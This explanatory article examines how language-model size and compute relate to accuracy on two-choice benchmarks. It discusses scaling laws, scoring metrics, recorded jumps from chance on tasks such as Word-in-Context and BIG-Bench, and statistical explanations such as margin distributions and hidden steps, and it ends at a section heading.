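# Jumps from chance to near-human accuracy as language models grow, and how to check them

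## How does a language model's size relate to its score on a two-choice test?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Models can differ in size by a factor of a thousand or more, and researchers compare them on standard tests. Many of these tests contain two-choice questions, which have two possible answers, one of them correct. Guessing gets about half of them right. On some tests, small models do no better than guessing, while much larger models score almost as well as people. Sometimes the scores rise gradually with size, and sometimes almost all of the rise occurs between one model and the next larger one. Researchers disagree about how much of a sudden rise is due to the models and how much is due to the way their performance is measured.

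A typical item, from the Word-in-Context test (*WiC*, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados 2018), pairs the sentence "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" with "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep". The test-taker must decide whether "bed" has the same meaning in both, and the correct answer is no. The answer is yes for half the items, so guessing yields 50%. The people who tried the test averaged 80%.

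To test a language model on the item, a researcher turns it into a text that stops just before the answer. The prompt in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 models, contains the two sentences, a question about whether the word is "used in the same way" in both, and finally "answer:". The model's answer then depends on the probabilities it assigns to "no" and "yes" as the next word.

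### Size, compute and pretraining loss

The model calculates those probabilities from its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Its size is the number of parameters. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. During training, the model receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words). After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the model assigns a higher probability to the tokens that came next in the text.

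Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Producing a prediction costs about two operations per parameter and token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustment costs about twice as much again. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. All eight GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so in that family compute grows in step with size. Elsewhere the two can come apart. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, give the example of two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher: Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but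 took a similar amount of compute.

Pretraining loss measures how well the finished model predicts text it has not seen. Each token contributes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and one of 0.01 contributes 4.6. The loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average over all tokens, and lower is better. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and carries the same information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a common measure across developers.

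Loss falls with size in a very regular way. For models with plenty of training data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

with N leaving out the parameters that merely encode tokens and their positions. This is a power law: multiplying the size by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. The formula gives losses of 2.83, 2.38, 1.99 and 1.67 for models of 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion parameters. The last two figures are extrapolations, since the models behind the fit stopped at 1.5 billion. But the GPT-3 models later carried the matching trend in compute two orders of magnitude further, with only small deviations.

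The loss cannot fall to zero, because no predictor can know every next word. A more general version therefore adds a floor, L∞, giving L = L∞ + A × C^(−α), where C stands for size, data or compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats this as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between experimental regimes. Recent data give that caution some support. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models to calculate that loss on a fixed body of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This comparison is by release date, and models released years apart can differ in data and method as well as size, so it does not directly measure the effect of size alone.

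Researchers plot size or compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal factors, because loss responds to proportional changes in them. The step from 1 to 10 billion parameters takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100 billion. This makes a power law easy to see, but readers can overlook large gaps between models. Six of the seven steps between neighbouring GPT-3 models multiply the size by between 1.7 and 2.8. The seventh, from 13 to 175 billion parameters, multiplies it by more than 13, which is nearly four doublings with no model in between.

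### Prompts and tuning

The prompt is the text that a researcher gives the model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction. A one-shot prompt puts one solved example before the question, and a few-shot prompt puts multiple solved examples there, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 experiments. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by continuing the training on examples of a task.

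The relation between size and score can depend on the prompt. In Winogrande, a two-choice test, the model must pick which of two nouns an ambiguous reference points to. The largest GPT-3 model scored 70.2% with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and 77.7% with 50 examples (few-shot), while the smallest scored 52.0% and 51.3%, respectively. Scores therefore rose more steeply with model size in the few-shot setting.

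A model fresh from pretraining, called a base model, continues text, so it may follow a question with another question. Developers therefore fine-tune most models on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that they tend to answer. The effect of this fine-tuning can also depend on model size. Wei and colleagues report that one early version lowered scores in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at around 100 billion, although other researchers soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions. A plot that mixes base and fine-tuned models is therefore hard to interpret.

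Researchers now usually test tuned models. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) asked open models to answer True or False to whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. On a version of the test with clearly distinct meanings, the tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters got 65.9% right and the one with 70 billion got 85.5%. Here too, neighbouring model sizes differ by a factor of almost nine, and two scores cannot show how accuracy changes between them.

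### From probabilities to a score

The usual method for scoring a base model compares probabilities and needs no written answer. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) sets out the calculation as a chain of steps, shown below for the "bed" item with invented numbers.

1. Read off the log probability of each option as the continuation of the prompt. Say −3.51 for "no", the correct option, and −3.91 for "yes".
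2. Undo the logarithm. This gives a = 0.03 for the correct option and b = 0.02 for the wrong one. These are probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which in the models of Kaplan and colleagues had 50,257 tokens. The remaining 0.95 belongs to all the other ways in which the text could go on.
3. Rescale to the two options by dividing by their sum: q = a / (a + b) = 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.6 for "no", which leaves 0.4 for "yes".
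4. Take the option with the higher probability as the answer. That is "no", so the item scores 1. Otherwise it would score 0.
5. Average the ones and zeros over all items.

The probability of an option with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts long options at a disadvantage. For most tests, the GPT-3 evaluation compared the likelihood per token. For three others, it divided each option's probability by its probability after "Answer:" alone, which corrects for phrases that are common regardless of the question.

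Four quantities come out of the same two numbers a and b. The margin is the log probability of the correct option minus that of the wrong one:

m = ln a − ln b

In the example m = 0.41. The rescaled probability depends on the margin alone, since q = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)). Accuracy is the share of items with a positive margin:

accuracy = (number of items with m > 0) / (number of items)

Cross-entropy on the correct answer is −ln q, here 0.51. Some researchers use −ln a instead, which takes the whole vocabulary into account and here equals 3.51, so it is worth checking which of the two a plot shows. The Brier score is the squared distance between the two rescaled probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the other:

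Brier = (1 − q)² + (0 − (1 − q))² = 2(1 − q)²

The Brier score in the example is 0.32. The score ranges from 0 for full confidence in the right option to 2 for full confidence in the wrong one, and an even split gives 0.5. For both cross-entropy and the Brier score, a test result is the average over items.

Three invented models on the same item show how differently these measures react:

| Model | a (correct) | b (wrong) | q | Margin | Item score | −ln q | Brier |
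|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.49 | −0.03 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 3.18 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

Model B gives the correct word ten times the probability that model A does, but still scores 0 because the wrong word's probability rose slightly more. Models A and C both score 1, though A gives the correct word only slightly more probability than the wrong one and C is nearly certain. A two-choice score depends on how the model divides probability between the two words. Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text and carries very little information about that division. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the link between a model's compute and its result on an item weakens over the chain of steps, most clearly at the rescaling in step 3 and again at the all-or-nothing choice in step 4.

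The same thing happens on real tests. Wei and colleagues studied six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Small models score close to chance on all six, but their cross-entropy on the correct answers improved with size even while their headline scores stayed flat. Researchers disagree about whether this is a reason to prefer the smoother measure.

### Jumps and breaks

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and one could not have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This definition combines an observation about scores with a claim about prediction, so we use a separate term for each. A jump is a large rise in score between two neighbouring models on a scale of size or compute, whatever its cause. A break is a jump that a smooth curve fitted to the other models does not account for.

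The few-shot results of GPT-3 on Winogrande, from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, contain the first without the second:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Rise over previous model | Rise per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 51.3% | | |
| 350 million | 52.6% | 1.3 points | 0.9 |
| 760 million | 57.5% | 4.9 points | 4.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 59.1% | 1.6 points | 2.1 |
| 2.7 billion | 62.6% | 3.5 points | 3.3 |
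| 6.7 billion | 67.4% | 4.8 points | 3.7 |
| 13 billion | 70.0% | 2.6 points | 2.7 |
| 175 billion | 77.7% | 7.7 points | 2.1 |

The last step has by far the largest rise in accuracy, but it also covers nearly four doublings in model size, so it looks like a jump if only neighbouring scores are compared. Between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points per doubling. At that rate, the largest model would have reached about 80.5%. It scored lower than that, so the last step is not a jump.

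Results on the Word-in-Context test fit a smooth curve less easily. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance with a one-shot prompt at every size, while Google's PaLM family rose well above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters. That is a jump, but calling it a break from a smooth curve requires a curve for the other models, and their scores at 50% fit a flat line about as well as the lower end of an S-shaped curve that is about to rise.

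Neither word means a mathematical discontinuity. A function is discontinuous at a point if its values on either side of the point stay apart no matter how close to it they are taken. Scores from a finite set of models cannot establish this, because a continuous curve can pass through any finite number of points at different sizes, if necessary by climbing very steeply between two of them. Training models of intermediate sizes narrows the interval in which the rise must happen, but cannot shrink it below one parameter. The data can show that a rise is too steep for a particular kind of curve, given the noise in the scores, so a claim of a break needs to specify the curve.

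## Which jumps from chance level have been recorded?

Most of the recorded jumps come from models from 2020 to 2022, which newer models have long since overtaken. The debate about emergence grew out of these jumps.

Wei and colleagues collected examples of jumps from chance level in their 2022 survey. They considered a model to lack an ability if it scored at random on a prompted task, and to have it if it scored well above random. Their eight main examples come from five model families and include three-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Only one of the eight, Word-in-Context, is a two-choice test.

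Two of the others, TruthfulQA and MMLU, are well-known tests with more than two options per question. TruthfulQA measures whether a model answers truthfully where people often repeat falsehoods. Its makers favored questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and no GPT-3 model beat chance on the test. DeepMind's smaller Gopher models also stayed at chance, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 points above it. MMLU consists of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, so guessing yields 25%. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than that. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (Tay, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports 43.9% for the largest GPT-3 model, 60.0% for the largest Gopher model and 67.6% for the largest Chinchilla model, compared with 34.5% for the average human rater.

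These large rises occur between models of very different sizes, so how accuracy changes at the sizes in between is unknown. The four Gopher models in the survey have 0.4, 1.4, 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so the last step is a 39-fold increase, or more than five doublings. The last step in the Chinchilla family is a tenfold increase.

Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench by the shape of their scaling curves. Their lists break down as follows:

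| Label | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Smooth rise with size | 58 |
| Emergent with LaMDA (137 billion) or GPT-3 (175 billion) | 25 |
| Emergent with PaLM | 42 |
| Flat: no model better than random | 45 |
| Other, such as too few items or no relation to size | 40 |

About a third of the tasks were labelled "emergent", slightly more than the share that improved smoothly. Two of the researchers assigned the labels by looking at the curves and agreeing on each emergent case. They conceded that "near-random" is a matter of judgement, and published the full lists rather than use a formula that would hide this judgement.

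A task was included in the 42 PaLM tasks if every earlier model was near chance and any PaLM model, even the one with 8 billion parameters, was not. On 14 of them, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3 did not, although both are larger and took more training compute. The inclusion of those 14 tasks reflects a difference between model families at least as much as an effect of size.

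The survey found no clear pattern in which kinds of tasks jump. Analogical reasoning and word sense disambiguation had some of the highest shares of emergent tasks. Arithmetic had a fairly low share, which surprised the researchers, since some of the first reported jumps were in arithmetic. Most categories contained fewer than twenty tasks, so these shares are rough.

### Word-in-Context

The best-documented jump on a two-choice test is PaLM's on Word-in-Context. GPT-3 and Chinchilla had stayed at chance on this test with a one-shot prompt, even after 3 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP of training, respectively. With more examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached about 55% on the development questions. That small lead over chance did not seem to come from the model's size, and it disappeared on the test questions whose answers the organizers keep on a server.

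GPT-3's developers thought the model's design might be the cause. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of "bed" in the first sentence cannot take the second sentence into account. A bidirectional model represents each word using the text on both sides. The developers also suspected the training objective, since GPT-3 learned to predict the next token, whereas some other models learn to fill in missing stretches of text. They proposed training a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size as a remedy.

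PaLM's results suggested that remedy was unnecessary. PaLM is a left-to-right model like GPT-3, but its largest version has 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3. *PaLM-E* (2023), a paper on versions of PaLM further trained on images and robot data, gives the exact one-shot scores. PaLM scored 50.6% with 8 billion parameters, 48.6% with 62 billion and 63.2% with 540 billion. The three PaLM-E models show the same pattern, with scores of 50.0%, 50.2% and 64.1%. They start from PaLM's parameters, so they are not an independent replication, but they make it less likely that the jump was a fluke of one evaluation.

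PaLM's result shows that a left-to-right model can beat chance on this test. Architecture could still affect how large a model must be to do so.

People averaged 80%, which is 30 points above chance. PaLM scored 13.2 points above chance, or 44% of the way to the human average, so this jump did not reach near-human accuracy.

There is also some evidence about what happened between the two levels. Tay and colleagues tested saved intermediate states of the largest PaLM model, this time with a zero-shot prompt. The compute figures below follow from 6 × N × D:

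| Training tokens so far | Training compute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 182 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 50.8% |
| 329 billion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 53.8% |
| 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 59.1% |

At the first of these three checkpoints, PaLM had used about as much compute as Chinchilla and, like Chinchilla, scored at chance level. Its accuracy then rose by about 3.5 percentage points per doubling of compute up to the second checkpoint, and by about 4.3 from the second to the third. This looks like a gradual rise rather than a sudden jump. However, three checkpoints from a single training run are weak evidence, and a partly trained large model may not behave like a fully trained smaller one.

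### Tasks picked because PaLM jumped

Tay and colleagues put together a set of 21 BIG-Bench tasks that provides more cases besides Word-in-Context. They looked for tasks on which PaLM's score was relatively flat from 8 to 62 billion parameters and then rose suddenly at 540 billion. They also included tasks on which even the largest model scored near random.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) lists four tasks in the set with two options each. Snarks presents two nearly identical sentences, one of which is sarcastic. *LangBridge* (2024) describes causal judgment as reading a short story and working out how a typical person would answer a question about it. Hyperbaton is about adjective order. For example, normal English has "a large old wooden box", not "a wooden old large box". In navigate, the model reads a list of movements and decides whether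 they lead back to the starting point. In one item, the walker turns right before each of four legs of 1, 6, 1 and 6 steps (the last given as 2 plus 4). The legs cancel out, so the answer is yes.

The scores below are for PaLM with 540 billion parameters and five examples in the prompt:

| Task | PaLM's accuracy | Points above 50% | Label in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snarks | 69.1% | 19.1 | Emergent with PaLM |
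| Causal judgment | 65.3% | 15.3 | Emergent with PaLM |
| Navigate | 55.3% | 5.3 | Flat |
| Hyperbaton | 54.2% | 4.2 | Emergent with PaLM |

Only snarks and causal judgment are well above chance. In the last two rows, hyperbaton is labelled emergent although it scores lower than navigate, which is labelled flat. This need not be a mistake, since Wei and colleagues may have looked at results with a different number of examples in the prompt. But it shows how much a label can depend on the evaluation and on which scores one counts as near-random.

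None of the four scores beats the average human rater. All four tasks belong to BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks from 2022. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that the selection left out every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average rater, and that PaLM was among the models considered. That rule allows scores slightly below the human average, so "near-human" has to be checked task by task.

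Tay and colleagues had good reason to choose these 21 tasks for their jumps, because they wanted to know whether a little extra training would help where PaLM struggled. On snarks, for instance, it raised the score to 86.1%. But the set cannot show how common jumps are, and on its own it makes them look like the normal effect of size. In the survey of 210 tasks, scores rose smoothly on 58 and did not rise at all on 45.

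Selecting tasks because they show jumps also exaggerates the jumps. Suppose two models both guess on 200 different two-choice tests of 200 items each. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so the larger model will lead by 10 points or more on about five of the tests by luck alone. A researcher who keeps only those five will see jumps even though both models were guessing. The effect is milder when the ability is real, but it still occurs because a task is more likely to be picked if the middle-sized model was unlucky and the largest was lucky.

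Luck of this kind does not explain the snarks score. On a 200-item test, 69.1% is more than five standard errors above guessing. A score four or five points above guessing, as on hyperbaton and navigate, would be only one to one and a half standard errors above it on a test of that length.

### Two-choice tests without a jump

PaLM's own results provide a comparison that does not depend on anyone's choice of jumps. The table that contains the Word-in-Context scores also covers five other tests with two options, using the same models and one-shot prompts:

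| Test | What the model must choose | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-in-Context | Same meaning or not | 50.6% | 48.6% | 63.2% |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, given a passage | 64.7% | 83.1% | 88.7% |
| Winogrande | What an ambiguous reference means | 68.3% | 76.8% | 83.7% |
| PIQA | How to do an everyday physical task | 76.1% | 80.9% | 83.9% |
| StoryCloze | The right ending of a story | 78.7% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
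| Winograd | What an ambiguous reference means | 82.4% | 85.3% | 87.5% |

On the last four tests, the smallest PaLM model already scored far above 50%, and accuracy rose less with the second increase in model size than with the first. Any rise from chance would have occurred in models with fewer than 8 billion parameters. GPT-3 models in that range were tested on Winogrande, and their accuracy rose gradually with size.

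It is less clear whether BoolQ shows a jump from chance. Accuracy rose by 18.4 points between 8 and 62 billion parameters, more than in the famous rise on Word-in-Context. The smallest model scored 64.7%, but that may have been close to chance, which is above 50% on BoolQ because the right answer to well over half of the questions is yes. Hardly anyone cites BoolQ as an example of emergence, perhaps because its curve does not start at 50%.

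*WinoDict* (2022) describes a test built from sentences with an ambiguous reference, in which the key word is replaced with an invented one that the prompt defines. The three smaller GPT-3 models and PaLM with 8 billion parameters scored close to random, and accuracy then rose steadily with model size and the number of examples. Without the definition, even the largest PaLM model scored at random, so the models were getting the answer from the definition.

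Quite small models do well on some later tests. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, which pairs each abstract from a neuroscience journal with a version whose findings have been altered. The test-taker picks the original. A model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity, so the model does not have to follow any instruction. The 171 human experts averaged 63.4%, and the 15 language models in the main comparison averaged 81.4%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

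The researchers then tested smaller models:

| Model | Parameters | BrainBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained only on neuroscience texts | 124 million | 63% |
| GPT-2, trained only on neuroscience texts | 774 million | 72% |
| TinyLlama, base model | 1.1 billion | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | 82.5% |

No model here is at chance, and the smallest matches the experts. The two GPT-2 models come closest to a clean comparison of sizes because they had the same training texts and procedure. They differ by 9 points over somewhat more than two and a half doublings in size. TinyLlama and Phi-3 had different training data, and Luo and colleagues attribute Phi-3's high score to the quality of its data, so the 12 points between these two models do not measure the effect of size. A sudden rise could still occur below 124 million parameters.

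BrainBench shows why a model's accuracy should be compared with how well people do on the same test. An accuracy of 63% equals that of the experts on BrainBench, but on Word-in-Context it is less than halfway from chance to the human average.

The most recent comparison across sizes tested models that take images as well as text. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) gave these models six tasks designed for children aged 5 to 12 and compared them with 1,547 children in Colombia, Canada and Germany. The open models ranged from 256 million to 38 billion parameters, and three commercial models served as an upper reference. Each model answered every item at least ten times, with the options in varying order, so that a preference for the first option would not be mistaken for knowledge.

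Accuracy rose with model size, roughly following a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of size. A logistic curve is S-shaped, with a steep middle and flat ends. Tan and colleagues saw the same broad trend within model families. This is only moderate evidence against sudden breaks, because they chose to fit that type of curve, the sizes of the commercial models are rough estimates, and most of the tasks have four options.

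Mental rotation is the only task with two options throughout. The test-taker sees a shape and picks the target that is a rotated copy rather than a mirror image. All models scored close to chance, including the commercial models GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Accuracy might still jump in larger models, or the problem might be one that size will not solve. Tan and colleagues note that these models are known to be weak at spatial tasks, and that special-purpose vision networks can do mental rotation very well.

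### Where the early jump tasks stand now

The BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM improved or struggled no longer distinguish between the leading models. By early 2025, the best models scored above 90% overall on BIG-Bench Hard. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) therefore introduced harder replacements, including new versions of snarks, navigate, hyperbaton and causal judgment. It also criticized the old format because eight of the 23 tasks had only two options, which made the baseline score from guessing high.

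Scores on Navigate have changed the most since the survey listed it among the tasks that no model could do. *GFlowPO* (2026), a paper on the automatic search for good prompts, reports 91.0%. Its best prompt includes instructions to add up the steps along two axes and to write out detailed calculations before the answer. PaLM scored 55.3% without such instructions, so the gain reflects both better models and a prompt that makes the task much easier.

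A model's score can depend heavily on the instruction it is given. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), PaLM 2-L, the successor to PaLM, scored between 37.6% and 78.4% on navigate with different instructions. Its scores ranged from 72.8% to 96.8% on hyperbaton and from 45.5% to 63.1% on causal judgment. The navigate and hyperbaton ranges are both wider than the whole rise that made Word-in-Context a standard example of a jump from chance.

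Much smaller models can now beat chance on Word-in-Context. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues tested a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that did slightly better than PaLM with 540 billion, though the Llama model was fine-tuned and their version of the test was limited to clearly distinct meanings.

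## How can steady improvement give a sudden rise in two-choice accuracy?

An item counts as right whenever its margin is above zero, however slightly, so a small change in a model's probabilities can make a large difference to its accuracy. This cutoff is the most common explanation for sudden rises. On a two-choice test, however, it explains only how steep the rise is, not why accuracy first stays at 50% over a wide range of model sizes.

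### The margin model

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Boaz Barak compares a benchmark to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once a typical jump is close to one metre. On a two-choice test, the margin corresponds to the height of the jump, and the hurdle is at zero.

Suppose a model's margins on all the items follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation s, the spread. The share of items with a positive margin is then

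accuracy = Φ(μ / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table gives the accuracy for three spreads:

| Mean margin μ | s = 0.25 | s = 1 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 69% | 55% |
| 1 | >99.9% | 84% | 60% |
| 1.64 | >99.9% | 95% | 66% |

A narrow spread of margins makes the rise steep. With a spread of 0.25, increasing the mean margin from 0 to 0.41 raises accuracy from 50% to 95%, while the typical probability of the correct option rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. With a spread of 4, accuracy doesn't reach 95% until the mean margin is 6.6, so the rise is gradual. The spread is probably narrow on tests whose items all come from one template, and wide on tests that mix topics and difficulties.

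Only the ratio of mean to spread matters. A model that doubles all its margins becomes more confident but gets no more items right.

### Why the cutoff does not explain a flat start

The accuracy curve Φ(μ/s) is steepest at 50%. With a spread of 1, raising the mean margin by 0.1 adds about 4 points of accuracy at chance level, 2.4 points at 84% and 1 point at 95%. If the mean margin starts at zero and grows by 0.25 with every doubling of model size, accuracy rises from 50% to 60, 69, 77, 84 and then 89%. The gains are largest at the start and then shrink, so steady growth from zero does not produce a long flat stretch followed by a jump.

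On a two-choice test, an ignorant model has margins around zero, so it is already at the hurdle. If its margins were far below zero, it would get nearly everything wrong. The comparison with a beginner at a hurdle describes tests where an ignorant model scores 0. The beginner starts far below the hurdle and almost never clears it, so the curve starts flat near 0%. *From Approximation to Emergence* has a similar example, in which a score grows with the logarithm of size and success jumps from 0 to 1 as the score passes a threshold.

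On Word-in-Context, the accuracies at the three checkpoints of PaLM's largest model correspond to ratios μ/s of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.23. The ratio grew by about 0.1 per doubling of compute. At that pace, a model with a quarter of the earliest checkpoint's compute would have an accuracy of roughly 44%, but smaller models scored about 50%. The scores are noisy, but if they are roughly right, the ratio cannot have grown at this pace all along.

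Something else must therefore cause the flat start. Either something keeps the average margin near zero in small models, or the margins do not form a single bell curve.

### The same curve in experiments on perception

Psychologists know this curve from their many experiments with two alternatives. For example, an observer looks at two patterns and says which has the higher contrast. The psychometric function gives the probability of a correct answer for each difference in contrast. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* (May and Solomon, 2013) derives it from a simple model in which each pattern produces an internal signal, random noise disturbs the signals, and the observer picks the pattern with the stronger signal. The probability of a correct answer then follows the upper half of the cumulative noise curve, from 0.5 to 1. This half is steepest at zero difference and has no S-shape.

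This is the margin model with a difference between signals in place of a difference between log probabilities. However, an observer's noise changes from trial to trial even if the patterns stay the same, while a model's margins vary because the items differ.

People's curves can nevertheless have a flat start. Researchers often fit them with a Weibull function:

accuracy = 1 − ½ × e^(−(x/α)^β)

Here x is the difference in contrast, α is the threshold at which accuracy reaches 82%, and β sets the shape. May and Solomon fitted this function to data from six studies. The typical β was about 1.4 when both patterns were clearly visible. It rises to about 3 when one of the two has no contrast at all and the observer has to detect the other. The formula gives these accuracies:

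| Difference in contrast | β = 1.4 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the threshold | 52% | 50% |
| Half the threshold | 66% | 56% |
| At the threshold | 82% | 82% |
| Twice the threshold | 96% | >99.9% |

May and Solomon show that β is approximately the product of two factors, one for the noise and one for how the internal signal grows with the stimulus. In detection, the curve starts flat because a very faint pattern produces almost no signal, and the signal then grows faster than in proportion to the contrast.

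A language model's curve could be flat for the same reason, and the logarithmic size axis would add to the effect. If μ/s grew in proportion to the number of parameters and reached 1 at 100 billion, accuracy would be 50.4% at 1 billion parameters, 54% at 10 billion and 84% at 100 billion. But pretraining loss gives no reason to expect such growth. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the loss falls by 0.38 from 1 to 10 billion parameters and by 0.32 from 10 to 100 billion, so a margin that followed the loss would grow slightly less in the second step. For μ/s to grow in proportion to size, something about the task itself must delay the growth.

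Psychologists also allow for guesses and slips. *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* gives the general form

accuracy = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)

with F an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, γ the guess rate (0.5 with two alternatives) and λ the lapse rate, which covers errors that have nothing to do with the stimulus. Leaving out λ can be costly. May and Solomon note that a single slip on an easy trial can make the fitted curve look far too shallow. Items with a wrong answer key could do the same to a model's curve.

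AI researchers have adopted the method. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) fits logistic curves to language models' success rates at different levels of difficulty, and defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. Random guessing also succeeds half the time on a two-choice test, so a curve for such a test must include the guess rate.

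### Hidden steps

Many questions take several steps to answer, and the score shows only whether the final answer was right. In navigate, the BIG-Bench task about returning to the starting point, the model has to keep track of every turn and every leg. Suppose there are k steps, each succeeds independently with probability p, and the model guesses if any of them fails. Then

accuracy = p^k + (1 − p^k) / 2

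| Reliability of each step | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% | 67% | 51% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 95% | 86% | 67% | 52% |
| 0.98 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 77% |

On a ten-step problem, a model that gets 70% of the steps right scores almost the same as one that gets none right. Barak makes the same point with coins. As a coin becomes more likely to land heads, the probability that k such coins all land heads stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the effect for exact-match scoring, where an answer counts only if all of it is correct. Accuracy under that scoring starts at 0%, but on a two-choice test, guessing raises the starting point to 50% and halves the rise.

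To see what this does to a plot against size, take an invented model family in which the error rate per step is 30% at 1 billion parameters and falls with the square root of size:

| Parameters | Reliability of each step | Accuracy with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 70% | 51% |
| 10 billion | 90.5% | 68% |
| 100 billion | 97% | 87% |
| 1 trillion | 99% | 95% |

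Reliability improves by 65 points between the two smallest models, while accuracy rises by about one point. Between 1 and 10 billion parameters, reliability improves by 20 points and accuracy by 17. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives a general rule for how long accuracy lags. If the error on one part falls as scale^(−α), success on items with k parts becomes visible at a scale about k^(1/α) times larger than for a single part. For ten parts and α = 0.5, that is a factor of 100.

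The assumption that a model either completes every step or guesses is crude. Vision researchers once made a similar assumption, that an observer either detects a stimulus or guesses, and May and Solomon report that several of its predictions turned out to be false. In navigate, a model that loses track would probably end up with a wrong position and answer "no" rather than guess. On a balanced test this gives the same average as guessing, because the model gets the "no" items right and the "yes" items wrong. The formula can therefore fit the overall score even if the assumption about guessing is wrong.

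Some evidence suggests that the guessing part is a fair approximation for current models. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a test of intuition about training neural networks, varied the number of answer options from one to ten. For each of four models, accuracy closely followed a + (1 − a)/n (R² of at least 0.94), where n is the number of options and a is the share of questions on which the model is certain of the answer. With two options, this is the formula above with a in place of p^k. However, each fit uses five points, and one of them is 100% by definition because the question has a single option.

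Barak does not think that hidden steps make a jump an illusion. Many real tasks require every step to succeed, and a person who needs the final answer gains nothing from a model that completes seven steps out of ten. People often do not know how to break a task into steps until someone has solved it, so the smooth improvement may be impossible to measure in advance.

### Opposed groups of items

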